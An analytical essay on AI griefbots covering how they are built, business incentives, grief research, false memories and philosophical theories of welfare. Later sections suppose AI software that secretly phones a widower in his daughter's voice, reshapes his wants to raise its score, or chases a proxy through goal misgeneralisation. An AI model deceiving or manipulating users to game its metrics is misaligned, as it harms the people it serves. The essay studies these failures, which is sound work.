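The maker of a griefbot starts with what the dead person left behind, such as the emails, texts, voice notes and social media posts listed in Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn*. Some people start before the death. According to The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot*, the founder of the company You, Only Virtual spent three years building a bot of his mother with her help, and finished just as she died.

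A developer can then train an existing language model further on the person's own messages, so that it picks up their vocabulary and humour. It is cheaper to leave the model unchanged and give it a written description of the person, perhaps with some sample messages, at the start of every conversation. Either way, the model writes each reply by predicting what someone like that would plausibly say next. If the griefbot speaks, another program reads the reply aloud in a voice modelled on recordings of the person.

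Much of what such a copy says comes from other people's writing. When the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015, she had thousands of messages they had exchanged, but the underlying network was also trained on more than 30 million lines of Russian text.

Some services only play back what the person recorded. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, whose customers record stories about their lives so that relatives can later ask questions and hear the stories back. A similar service, StoryFile, answers questions by selecting from videos that the person recorded. A widower with forty recorded stories will have heard them all within weeks. He can replay them, but a griefbot that generates its replies can keep giving him new ones for as long as he uses it.

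Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market. What a seller gains from a grieving customer depends on how it charges. Project December recreates the dead for a small fee, according to the University of Cambridge, and a seller that charges once loses nothing if the customer never comes back. HereAfter AI charges a subscription, so it benefits when customers keep returning. A flat subscription doesn't reward extra hours, because the company pays for the computing time each conversation uses. Its most profitable customer might talk to a copy of his late wife twice a month and never cancel, but the company loses money when a customer feels ready to stop.

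A company that funded a griefbot through advertising would earn more the longer people used it. Researchers at Cambridge imagine a service called MaNana that imitates a dead grandmother. It comforts her grandchild until a premium trial ends, then starts recommending food delivery companies in her voice. The grandchild feels this disrespects the grandmother's memory. The case is hypothetical, but it requires only a griefbot and a business model that many free apps already use.

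### What theories of grief predict

An older view of mourning, usually traced to Freud, holds that people recover by gradually withdrawing their attachment from the person who died. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) develops this view using predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and corrects itself when it is wrong. The theory suggests an obvious danger for the widower. For forty years he has expected to hear his wife in the kitchen, and each silent evening weakens that expectation a little, but a replica that answers him would sustain it.

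Many grief researchers no longer think mourners have to let go. They study continuing bonds, the relationships people keep with the dead through photographs, visits to a grave or conversations in their heads. According to *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, research indicates that such bonds can help people adjust to a death and recover a sense of who they are. But the relationship has to change to reflect the loss. The widower might come to think of his wife as someone whose advice he can still imagine. A replica that asks what he would like for supper tomorrow lets him carry on the marriage as though she were still alive.

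The dual-process model, developed by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, is more useful for thinking about quantity. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model divides grieving into loss-oriented activity, which includes yearning for the person and going over what happened, and restoration-oriented activity, which means adapting to life without them, for example by learning to cook or making new friends. In healthy grieving, people move back and forth between the two. Those who get stuck in either are at greater risk of prolonged grief disorder.

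Most time with the replica would be loss-oriented and would take up hours the widower might have spent rebuilding his life. The model is therefore a reason to expect that some time with the replica helps and too much harms, though it has no threshold for how many hours is too many. What they talk about also matters. If the replica took him through his wife's recipes and then encouraged him to invite the neighbours round, the conversation would help with restoration.

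Prolonged grief disorder entered both of the main diagnostic manuals in 2022. Symptoms must last at least six months under the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, or twelve months under the American one, DSM-5. They must also cause serious distress, or interfere with ordinary life, beyond what is expected in the person's culture or religion. The American criteria require intense longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, nearly every day for at least the past month, and at least three of eight further symptoms. These include disbelief about the death, avoiding reminders that the person is dead, and difficulty returning to friends and interests.

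A replica might ease the widower's longing while making all three of those other symptoms worse, and a calmness score would measure only the relief. A company can also sell him a subscription in the week of the funeral, months before any clinician can diagnose the disorder.

### What users have told researchers

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 griefbot users in China, aged 17 to 40, whom they recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. The participants had used their griefbots for between one month and two years, with a median of six and a half months. Seventeen had used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, so they did not need a product designed for mourners.

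Most participants reported relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the imitation, she felt her grandmother was forgiving her, and it helped even though she knew it wasn't real. Another woman had tried confiding in a friend, who told her that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Participants valued a listener that was available at any hour and that they could not wear out.

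They also worked hard on the likeness. They chose which memories to enter, left out family secrets and corrected replies that sounded wrong. When one man's griefbot of his uncle forgot things, he attributed it to his uncle's advanced age. Not all of this made the imitation more accurate. A woman whose father had been stubborn and stern said she would gradually forget that side of him because she didn't want him to become like that.

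Many participants were wary of relying on their griefbots too much, and one said he was afraid of truly treating his as the friend he had lost. Mistakes helped keep them wary, because a reply that contradicted their memories could break the illusion and make them step back. Better language models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, which may remove one of the few current limits on how absorbed people become.

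Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, studied first encounters rather than long-term use. Sixteen people aged 22 to 50 described a relative or friend who had died, then spent about 20 minutes with each of two imitations, in random order. One, which the researchers call a reincarnation, wrote in the first person as the dead person. The other, a representation, described that person from the outside, like a family archivist. A researcher behind the scenes passed each message to GPT-4, checked the answer and pasted it into the chat, so replies took 60 to 90 seconds.

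Participants generally preferred the first-person version. One felt she was getting closure she had badly needed. Another thanked her grandmother for keeping a promise to visit after death and asked her to come again. A researcher who had chosen the field after losing his sister told the University of Colorado Boulder that he had been "completely wrong" and that people had found it amazing.

The difference between the two versions mattered less than Manning and colleagues had expected. Several people wrote to "grandma" or "grandpa" right after the software had introduced itself as someone speaking about their grandparent. Nobody mistook the first-person version for a narrator. Reminding the widower that he isn't really talking to his wife may therefore do little to stop him from treating the copy as her.

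People also cared more about tone than about facts. One man could not get back into the conversation after a greeting his stepfather would never have used. Another participant was astonished when the imitation asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" GPT-4 had only a short description to work from, and that question would suit many people, so a strong sense of the dead person's presence is poor evidence that the imitation is accurate.

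Participants' worries were about what might happen later. One wasn't sure he would like the person he would become after months of use, and others were more afraid for a vulnerable relative than for themselves. Nobody could have become dependent in 20 minutes, so the study is evidence that people fear dependence, but not that griefbots cause it. Marketplace introduced the study by calling its results positive, which is a fair description of a first conversation. KUNC's *Meet the CU researcher exploring how AI could help us reconnect* (2025) reports that Google gave $75,000 for work in this area to a team that includes Jed Brubaker, one of the study's researchers.

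Neither group of participants was much like the widower. Of the 42 people in the two studies, only one had lost a partner, and that was a boyfriend. In the American study, nine of the 16 deaths had happened at least five years earlier. The Chinese study's one-month minimum excluded anyone who tried a griefbot, found it unbearable and stopped within days, which would make griefbots look better than they are.

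Other research has mostly collected opinions about griefbots. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, some participants feared that a griefbot would distort the dead person's identity, and one dismissed it as "just a collection of data". *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning* examines whether bereaved relatives of cancer patients would accept the technology. Such studies can show who might try a griefbot, but not how using one would affect them.

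No published trial seems to have randomly given griefbots to some bereaved people and tracked everyone's grief over the following months. Hatherley and colleagues favour exploring griefbots as a therapy, but accept that the evidence does not yet show whether griefbots work or are safe.

### Memories that come from the software

One of the women Li and Lan interviewed showed an old photograph to the imitation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman did not remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

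Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calls this danger mnemonic distortion in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument that a griefbot misrepresents the dead person and the user absorbs the misrepresentation, so part of what the user believes about that person comes from the software. At worst, the inventions replace real memories.

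Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without griefbots. People reconstruct the past each time they recall it, and hearing a brother's version of events can change how someone remembers their mother. A griefbot adds a problem that Ward calls boundary conflation. Some of its replies may echo what the dead person wrote, others extend that person's views to new subjects, and others are invented, but they all come in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one already knows well. Most of the book matches what the reader knows, so the reader believes the rest, and nothing on the page shows which passages the biographer made up.

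Ward argues that the problem is made worse because people overestimate how accurate language models are, they tend to trust a source that responds to them more than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their thinking. Ward also argues that even a user who wants only to feel close to his wife, and isn't looking for information, will get new claims about her. If he asks the replica about this morning's news, he comes away with an idea of what she would have thought of it, which a photograph of her could not give him. Ward does not think distortion is inevitable and argues that the risk depends on how designers build the system.

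A griefbot could plausibly give people false memories, and laboratory experiments offer some support for this. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, simulated interviews with witnesses to a crime and found that chatbots asking suggestive questions increased false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another experiment, in which chatbots slipped small falsehoods into conversations. Both experiments were designed to mislead people, whereas a griefbot usually invents things while being agreeable. It might be more persuasive than the chatbots in the experiments because it uses a voice the listener trusts, or less persuasive because the listener knew the person it imitates.

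There is little direct evidence from griefbot users. Li and Lan conclude that real and generated memories blur together over time, but the woman with the photograph noticed that something was wrong. Someone who fully accepted an invented memory would not know to tell an interviewer about it, so interviews cannot show how often that happens. Researchers could find out by recording what people remember about the dead person before they start using a griefbot, asking again a year later, and checking any new memories against the griefbot's transcripts.

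A replica could soon generate more words than the widower's wife left behind. Suppose her letters to him come to 100,000 words. A replica that does half the talking, at 150 words a minute, produces 4,500 words an hour. If he talks to it for four hours a week, it will pass her total in less than six weeks. At 20 hours a week, it will take about eight days. Four hours was the best amount for him in the 20-hour model, but that model did not account for his memories. Limiting his hours would only slow the build-up, so it would also help if the replica marked which of its statements came from her letters.

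### The case for an ending

Hatherley and colleagues propose two ways to use griefbots in therapy. The first builds on the empty chair exercise, in which a client speaks to a chair as though the dead person were sitting in it, perhaps to apologise or say goodbye. A griefbot could reply as that person. The second treats making the griefbot as art therapy, much as some clients draw the dead person or put together a scrapbook. The client might benefit from choosing letters for the griefbot and deciding how the person would have phrased things, even if nobody talked to it for long afterwards.

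Hatherley and colleagues base their case on the similarity to existing therapy, in which therapists use imagined conversations to help people grieve. They also draw on the idea that users are mostly playing make-believe. Kuyda, for example, knew that she wasn't talking to Mazurenko. But they concede that grief can make this attitude hard to keep up. Rebecca Nolan, who built a "Dadbot" of her late father, learned while working on it that her mother was dying. She had been wary of the project from the start, yet part of her still hoped that if it succeeded she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

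A therapist could notice a hope like that and talk about it. Each therapy session also ends, as eventually does the course, and the person who decides whether the client needs more is not selling subscriptions. In eight weekly one-hour sessions, the widower could say what he had never managed to say to his wife and still have nearly all his time for other things.

Outside therapy, nobody has to plan for how someone will stop using a griefbot. The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann has argued since 2022 against unrestricted use and for treating griefbots as medical devices. Their makers would then have to prove that they are harmless and that they help people with prolonged grief. This standard would be demanding, and it would direct griefbots towards the people who may find it hardest to stop using them, so the proposal makes most sense with a clinician involved. It would also exclude people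 who are grieving normally and would like to hear a familiar voice now and then.

A fixed end also has drawbacks. Losing the replica could feel like a second bereavement, especially if the widower had no say in the date. If he had few friends and no family nearby, it might take away one of the better parts of his week. A gradual reduction that he agreed to at the start would avoid some of this. The Cambridge researchers also want companies to develop sensitive procedures for retiring griefbots.

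### What over-supply would look like

A griefbot could give the widower too much in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| What the griefbot does | What studies have found | What people fear | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays available at all hours | Users value this, and some limit their own use | It fills the time in which they would rebuild their lives | Hours spent with the griefbot and with other people, month by month |
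| Never tires of listening | Users are glad not to burden their friends | Friends and relatives come to seem like hard work | How rewarding people find company, with and without a griefbot |
| Agrees where the dead person would have argued | Users correct their griefbots and let harsh traits fade | A more flattering character displaces the real person | Whether relatives who don't know the source of a reply think it is in character |
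| Returns after the user has tried to stop | No cases in either interview study | People cannot end the relationship | How many people resume after an unprompted message, compared with people who receive none |

Agreement is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the widower asks the replica, instead of an ordinary chatbot, whether he can skip Sunday lunch with his daughter. His wife would have told him to stop being silly and go. A replica trained on his ratings would learn to tell him to rest, and he might take that as her opinion. It would be a poor copy of her, whether or not any copy could replace her.

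The fear that a griefbot might keep coming back so far rests mostly on hypothetical scenarios. PetaPixel's *Study Warns That AI ‘Griefbots’ Could Become a Burden* (2024) describes one from Cambridge in which griefbots in effect haunt people with painful reminders of the dead. Li and Lan's interview questions included whether the AI ever made contact first, but their paper reports no findings about it. The widower's replica comes back after he sends it away, like Harey in *Solaris*, and a company could produce a similar effect by sending him a notification a week after he cancels.

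The best way to tell whether a griefbot helps or harms its users would be to measure grief itself for a year or more, at times when the griefbot is off. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because most people's grief eases with time.

Researchers could randomly assign recently bereaved people who want a griefbot to three groups. One would have only letters and photographs, another a griefbot that ended after eight weeks, and the third a griefbot with no end date. If griefbots support a healthy continuing bond, people in the third group should gradually use theirs less, and their grief should ease at least as quickly as everyone else's. If griefbots over-supply comfort, the third group's use should stay level or rise, and after a year they should be grieving more and seeing fewer people than the group whose griefbots had ended.

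The trial would need about 175 people in each of its three groups, or 525 altogether before allowing for dropouts, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small difference between any two groups (three-tenths of a standard deviation). An ethics committee might hesitate to approve unlimited use of a griefbot by people in the first weeks of mourning. If so, researchers could recruit existing users and randomly offer half of them a plan for tapering off.

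Companies could answer part of the question by checking their own records to see whether customers visit less often over the months. A decline would be mildly encouraging, although people also stop using products that disappoint them. A customer who still visited every evening after a year would be harder to interpret. He might have a settled ritual, like someone who tends a grave, or he might have stopped doing anything else with his evenings, and the records would look the same in both cases.

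## Can someone who feels happy still have been harmed?

Suppose the widower is the customer who has stopped doing anything else with his evenings. He spends 20 hours a week with the replica for the last 15 years of his life. His daughter visits at Christmas. He is content, he regrets nothing, and he dies thinking the replica was the best present his children ever gave him.

The replica may have harmed him even if he is content, because harm involves a comparison. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, adopts a common definition, on which harming someone means making their life as a whole worse in some respect than it would otherwise have been. A pleasant life can still be worse than the alternative. Over-supply is a narrower charge, because it requires that he be worse off overall and not just in some respect.

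To compare the two lives, we need a theory of welfare, an account of what is good for a person in itself and not just as a means. Money is good for the widower only because of what he can do with it. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted these theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a broader classification, but most philosophers still use Parfit's.

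### What each theory implies about the widower

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended on how intense it was and how long it lasted. The best argument for hedonism starts from the idea that nothing can harm people without affecting how their lives feel to them. In support, Bramble argues that if fame could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could benefit them after death. Van Gogh became enormously famous after he died, yet this doesn't seem to make his lonely life a fortunate one. The argument is not conclusive, since the fame might have improved his life a little. Bramble accepts this but sees no principled reason why such benefits would always be small.

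A hedonist could still conclude that the replica harmed the widower, because he was content for those 15 years but might have been happier without it. He may also have misjudged how he felt. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on people who stop noticing a refrigerator's whine and realise only when it ends that it had been making them miserable. The widower could likewise have been lonely without realising it, because nothing interrupted the loneliness.

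John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures were better in kind than others, and that people who had experienced both could judge between them. The widower seems well qualified to judge, after 40 years with his wife and 15 with the replica. But by the end, some of his memories of the marriage may have come from the replica.

The hardest case for hedonism is one in which he feels no difference. Suppose the software detects that calls from his daughter cheer him up, but she is often too busy to ring, so it starts calling him in her voice. He never finds out, and he enjoys the calls as much as he would have enjoyed hers. A hedonist has to accept that the man has lost nothing. Bramble considers a similar case, a businessman whose family secretly despises him, and replies that nobody could fake love for years without the difference affecting how the businessman's life felt. That may be true of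 families, but it is risky to assume the same of software that improves every year.

On the simplest desire theory, the best life for the widower is the one that best fulfils his actual desires. If he wants his daughter to ring him, the false calls leave that desire unfulfilled, whether or not he knows they are false. The theory appeals mainly because it ties his good to what he cares about. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that his good could fail to engage him in any way.

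The hardest case for desire theories of well-being comes from Parfit. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure and promises a free supply for life. You will wake every morning with a powerful desire for the drug, and you will fulfil it. If well-being is simply the sum of fulfilled desires, this is an excellent offer. Parfit responded by counting only desires about how one's life should go as a whole, and few people want a life like that. This response handles the drug case better than the replica case, because after a few years the widower may want exactly the life he has.

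Another version counts only informed desires, the ones he would have if he knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. This deals well with ordinary mistakes. If he turns down Sunday lunch because he wrongly believes his daughter invites him out of duty, his informed desire is to go. But people can keep some odd wishes however much they learn. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The widower could likewise learn everything about grief, griefbots and his daughter's feelings, and still choose 20 hours. An informed-desire theorist would then have to accept that 20 hours was best for him, and some would do so willingly.

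According to objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list usually includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, and it can include pleasure. These theories explain most directly what is wrong with the false calls, which deprive the widower of his daughter's company and leave him believing something untrue. But Railton's objection applies fully to these theories, since it is strange to insist that achievement is good for a man who has no interest in it.

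Bramble answers Railton with the example of a retired colonel who has renounced love as weakness. The colonel's long-lost daughter gets in touch and, to his disgust, he begins to feel close to her. Those feelings might be the best thing that ever happened to him. Bramble uses the story to defend hedonism, but a list theorist can use it too, by counting the relationship as a good as well as the feeling. List theorists have no agreed way of weighing the goods on their lists, so they may all say that the widower lost something valuable and still disagree about whether 15 calm years made up for it.

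### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he introduced in 1974 and described again in 1989, is the best-known objection to hedonism. It can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem, or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, you forget that you ever chose it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument as follows:

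1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Nozick asks readers whether they would plug in, but on Bramble's reading he does so only to make the first premise vivid. Other philosophers base their argument on the choice itself. They argue that most people refuse, that the best explanation for this is that they value reality for its own sake, and that they most likely value it because contact with reality is good for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers this version more convincing. It is also the version that experiments can test.

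The widower's house is a much milder case, since he can leave it and mostly knows that he is talking to software. *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* applies Nozick's argument to companions such as Replika and warns that their instant gratification can replace ways of coping that do people more lasting good. A hedonist can share that worry, because it is partly about future happiness. Nozick stipulates that his machine never fails to please, so his thought experiment tests whether anything besides happiness matters.

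Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever life they already have. He therefore reversed the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reports. In his version, a stranger comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a simulation, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If people cared mainly about reality, most should say yes.

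Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he had students judge either Nozick's original case or one of several variants. In one variant they advised Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way (*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 2017). Weijers later asked American adults about a machine for themselves, and told some of them that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own (*Experience Machine Experiments*, 2018).

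| What people considered | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| Already inside, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 24 | 13% |
| Already inside, real life is as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | 82 | 45% |
| Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
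| A machine for themselves (2018) | 140 | 58% |
| The same, with friends and family in other machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's results suggest that familiarity matters, but they are weaker than they look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the 13 per cent without mentioning that the real life on offer was in prison, which is a good reason to stay in the machine, familiar or not. With 24 people in a group, the difference between the undescribed life and the one in Monaco is a single student. Rowland also objects that reversing the story makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing it. About half the students offered the undescribed life were still willing to give up the only life they knew for it, which would be surprising if reality had no appeal for them.

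Another criticism is that people don't imagine the machine as described. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that it would break down. Weijers thought that another tenth had imagined bad features that the story didn't include, though he counted answers in this group that called the machine unnatural, which is close to Nozick's own reason for refusing. Even if we discard all these answers, about 37 of the 66 refusals remain, against 13 people who chose the machine. Philosophers did no better in a study by Guido Löhr, where 46 per cent of those who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

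Rowland's 90 per cent supports Nozick less strongly than it appears to, because of what philosophers call the freebie problem. If Boris will be equally happy either way, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality for him. Rowland also did not let participants answer that the choice made no difference, though only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that they would have given that answer. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but when the machine is much more enjoyable, as in Weijers's version of Boris, a slight majority think the pleasure outweighs reality.

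The 2018 results are the most relevant to the widower. Acceptance of the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when people learned that everyone close to them had already entered it, even though nobody would meet anyone else inside. Much of what people fear losing seems to be their friends and family, and reality appeals to them far less without them. The widower has already lost his wife, but his daughter still lives nearby.

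Some hedonists accept that plugging in seems bad and try to explain the feeling away. Matthew Silverstein argues that we want to stay in touch with reality because doing so has usually made us happy, and that our judgements about welfare reflect this desire. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty and real achievement survived better. Bramble replies that neither account explains how wanting something for oneself turns into the judgement that it is good for everybody. Hedonists who argue this way also need to say which judgements about welfare we can still trust, since evolution and habit presumably shaped the appeal of pleasure as well.

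The experiments have made it hard to use the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism, as textbooks long did. They have not shown that only feelings matter, and no survey could, because most people might be wrong about what is good for them.

### Wants that adapt to what is available

Bramble argues that the experience machine is a problem for desire theories too. A few people say they would gladly plug in, and most of us feel they would be making a mistake, even though they would be getting what they want. Philosophers and economists have studied a more common version of this problem called adaptive preferences, which are wants people adjust to fit what they can get.

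Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, but he still has no grapes. Elster distinguished this kind of change, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately deciding to want less, as when someone with a bad knee gives up running and takes up chess.

The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by satisfaction because people who have been poor for a long time often learn to expect little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their hardship hardly shows in what they report. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in 40 did. Sen thought the widows had learned not to expect good health, or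 not to see their own health as something to complain about, rather than that they were healthier.

Martha Nussbaum describes a woman in Kerala who carried bricks for most of her working life. She earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but she did not think this was wrong. Nussbaum responds with a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, whatever they have learned to settle for. She doesn't treat every adaptation as a loss, since children who want to fly like birds grow out of it and are probably better off.

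The widower adapts in two ways. He stops expecting his wife to come back, which nearly everyone would call healthy. He also stops wanting his daughter's company as he gets used to the replica's. This second change resembles the fox's change of mind, except that nobody had put the grapes out of the fox's reach. The widower's software made his daughter's visits less appealing and supplied the alternative, which raised its own score. It also changed him by giving him plenty of company, while Sen and Nussbaum were writing about people who had too little.

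Suppose a man has ten wishes and an AI can fulfil six of them. It could find a way to fulfil the other four, or it could lead him to stop caring about them. If the AI is scored on the share of his wishes that are fulfilled, its score rises from 60 to 100 per cent in both cases, but in the second he gets nothing new. His satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the AI has served him well, because the AI can influence what he wants.

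The origin of a want matters most to desire theorists. A hedonist cares about it only if it affects how much pleasure the man gets, and a list theorist would count the loss of his daughter's company as a harm regardless of where the want came from. Counting only informed desires helps if we can say what he would want without the software's influence. He could spend a month away from the replica and then choose again, although at first he might simply miss it. This reasoning calls for some caution, because anyone can dismiss another person's contentment as adaptation, and old people often hear this from children who disapprove of how they live.

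### Whether a copy could be the person he loves

The widower may believe the replica is more than a source of comfort. Whether he could be right depends on whether people love a particular person or that person's qualities, which a copy might share.

Grau's *Love, Loss, and Identity in Solaris* examines this question through Steven Soderbergh's 2002 film of Lem's novel, in which Kelvin's dead wife is called Rheya. Grau begins with Nozick's observation that love is historical. People may fall in love because of someone's wit or kindness, but they come to love that individual, and they don't transfer their love to someone else with the same qualities or better ones. A person who would happily accept a wittier replacement seems to have loved only their partner's wit.

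In the film, the copy of his wife that Kelvin has come to accept tells him that she came from his memories, and that she is suicidal because that is how he remembers his wife. When she asks what sort of life they could have, he answers that it is enough for him. Grau finds this disturbing and thinks Kelvin disrespects both women. If he were really attending to his wife, he would notice that she wasn't there, and if he cared about the copy, he would notice that she was somebody else. Even if Grau is right about how Kelvin treats them, it does not follow that Kelvin has harmed himself.

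Parfit took the opposite view of copies. He started from the fact that people can survive losing half their brain. If surgeons transplanted your whole brain into another body, you would presumably go with it, so you would also survive if they transplanted only half and destroyed the rest. Now suppose they put each half into a different body. The two people who wake up have equally good claims to be you, but you cannot be two people. It also seems wrong to say that you died, since you would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's mind, and that being the same person does not matter in itself.

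Parfit applied this to love by imagining a woman, Mary Smith, who makes a duplicate of herself. The duplicate has an exactly similar body and the same memories and character. He thought that someone who loves Mary ought to love the duplicate too, because there is no good reason not to. Grau is not persuaded, but grants that on Parfit's view the film's ending, which may show a copy of Kelvin reunited with a copy of Rheya, could be happy.

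Parfit's argument would not help the widower, because the replica of his wife is not nearly a good enough copy. It has no body, and none of her memories beyond what her letters and recordings preserve. On Grau's view, no copy could be her. Whether the replica fulfils the widower's desire depends on what he wants. It lets him hear her voice every evening, but it has never let him be with her.

### Wants that stop at what a person can imagine

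People can only ask for things they have some idea of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this limit by imagining humans whose purpose is to serve ants by doing what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. The humans stand for an AI far more intelligent than we are, and several of them leave memoirs.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, which is what the ants care about. When a disease makes the colonies collapse, the humans are not especially troubled, because fighting disease was never one of their tasks. The next humans have more freedom but a badly chosen reward. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of killing them, and the ants could never understand what is going on.

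Later, humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies die. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides, after some controversy, that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

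The Council's difficulty is a serious problem for informed-desire theories. An ant that understood physics would be so unlike ordinary ants that its wishes might not be evidence of what is good for them. Conitzer suggests that the Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But the Council would then be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants, and no longer on anything the ants had asked for.

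The widower's situation is much less extreme. He asks for his wife's voice because it is the only remedy he can think of, and he may never have heard of a bereavement group or imagined that he would enjoy one. Software that served only the wants he could already name would be like the humans with their spears. Unlike an ant, though, he can listen to an explanation or try the group one Tuesday. The ant example shows that fulfilling every want a person has can leave out something that would have helped more, but it applies much better to an AI with options nobody could explain to us.

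### Where the theories agree about over-supply

In the earlier model of the widower's week, his welfare was 2√x + 4√(20 − x), where x is his hours with the replica. The 4 stood for all the good that the rest of his life does him. A hedonist would count only the part of that good that is pleasure. If we call that part h, the widower's happiness is 2√x + h√(20 − x), and the number of hours that maximises it depends on h.

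| Pleasure in the rest of his life (h) | Happiest number of hours | Happiness with no replica | Happiness at its peak | Happiness at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Twenty hours makes him less happy than a smaller amount would, unless the rest of his life gives him no pleasure. Hedonists would call that over-supply, and so would list theorists, unless other things on their list improved enough to make up for it. Desire theorists would normally agree, since nearly everyone wants to be happier, though a man who wanted only the replica could be an exception. In cases like this, researchers can decide whether the software went wrong without settling what welfare is. They only have to find out whether he would have been happier with less, which is a difficult empirical question.

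The theories disagree about smaller amounts of time with the replica. Suppose h is 2, so that half the good in the rest of his life is pleasure and half is something else, such as being a father to his daughter. As his time with the replica goes from four hours to ten, his happiness rises from 12.0 to 12.6, while his welfare, counting everything, falls from 20.0 to 19.0. The extra six hours harm him only if more than feeling counts. The false calls in his daughter's voice are a clearer example, because they do not change his happiness at any point in the 15 years.

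## How does this failure differ from malice?

Most people would think a person cruel for phoning a lonely man in his daughter's voice for 15 years. The widower's software could make the same calls because they raise its score, without wishing him any harm. Malevolence means wanting someone to be harmed, either for its own sake or for enjoyment. The man loses just as much whether or not the software is malevolent, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop it.

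### Four systems in the same house

Four very different systems could keep the widower with the replica for 20 hours a week. The one his children first installed optimises a bad proxy, his calmness score. If he became distressed, its response would depend on whether the wristband detected it. Weeping would raise his pulse, so the software would try something else, perhaps a softer voice. But if he told his daughter over lunch that he had come to dread his evenings, his score would not change and the software would carry on as before. His children could correct it by choosing a better objective, which it would then pursue just as hard.

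A system can also learn an unintended goal from a good objective. Suppose a careful company tests its replica software in 200 homes for a month. A nurse visits each home and rates how well the person's life is going, and the company trains the software to raise those ratings. Everyone in the trial is newly bereaved and talks to a replica for at most four hours a week, so people who talk more do better. The software learns to prolong the conversations, and it still does so years later, when they no longer do any good.

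Many researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A reader commenting on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, going for the coin and going right had the same result. When the coin was on the other side of the level, the program still went right.

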